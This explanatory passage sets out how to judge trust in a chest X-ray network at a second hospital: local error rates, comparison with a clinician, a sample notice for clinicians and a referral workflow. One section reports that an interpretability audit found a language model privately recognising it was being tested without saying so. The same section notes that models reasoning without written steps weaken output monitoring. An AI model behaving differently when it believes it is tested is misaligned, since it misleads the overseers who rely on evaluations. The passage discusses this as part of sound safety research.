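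The score also requires labels, so the second hospital can't compute it for unlabelled images, and a score from the first hospital describes only that hospital. Neither score accounts for the fact that missing a case of pneumonia may be much worse than a false alarm, or measures what clinicians do with the network's answers.

### How AI developers use evidence from inside their models

Developers of large language models now use evidence from inside a model when deciding how far to trust it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The tool has two parts, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description.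 Training rewards accurate reconstruction.

The descriptions helped the auditors find cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its answer. Such cases matter for trust because a model that recognises a test may behave differently when people use it. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, so a plausible description could still be wrong. The team therefore checked its findings with independent methods, such as changing the prompt.

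Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted its priorities towards research that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading a model's output and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use monitors that inspect activations directly.

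The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. The hospital should treat a probe or an imitator with similar caution. Its results can justify investigating further or withholding trust, but they are not enough to justify trusting the network.

### What to tell the people who use the network

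A report for clinicians should name the data behind each figure, give its uncertainty, and state when not to rely on the network. If it includes an explanation from an imitator, it should give the imitator's fidelity on local images. Frequencies are a sensible choice for error rates, given their effect in the deception study. For the second hospital, the notice could be:

> We tested the network on 200 of this hospital's X-rays. It was wrong on 58 of them, so we expect about 29 wrong answers in every 100 (probably between 23 and 35). The developer's figure of 10 in 100 comes from another hospital. On the same 200 X-rays, our clinician was wrong on 40. A different answer from the network is not a good reason to change your diagnosis. The decision tree supplied with the network gives a different answer from the network on 19 of every 100 X-rays here, so it is not a reliable way to explain the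 network's diagnoses. We have too few portable X-rays to judge the network's accuracy on them separately.

The comparison with the clinician is uncertain too. Of the 200 images, the clinician alone was right on 42 and the network alone on 24, a difference of 9 percentage points. The standard error for paired results is 4 points, so the clinician's true advantage is probably between 1 and 17 points. Other clinicians may be better or worse than this one, so the hospital should repeat the comparison with several of them, and again after any change to the network, the scanners or the mix of patients.

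The network could still be useful at the second hospital if clinicians don't simply follow it. They could make their diagnoses first and send the 33% of images on which the network disagrees to a second radiologist. They are right on 21 of every 33 disputed images, or 64%, so the second radiologist would have to do better than that to justify the extra work. If the second radiologist were right on 75% of them, overall accuracy would rise from 80% to about 84%. The second radiologist would not see the 8% of images on which the clinician and the network make the same wrong diagnosis.
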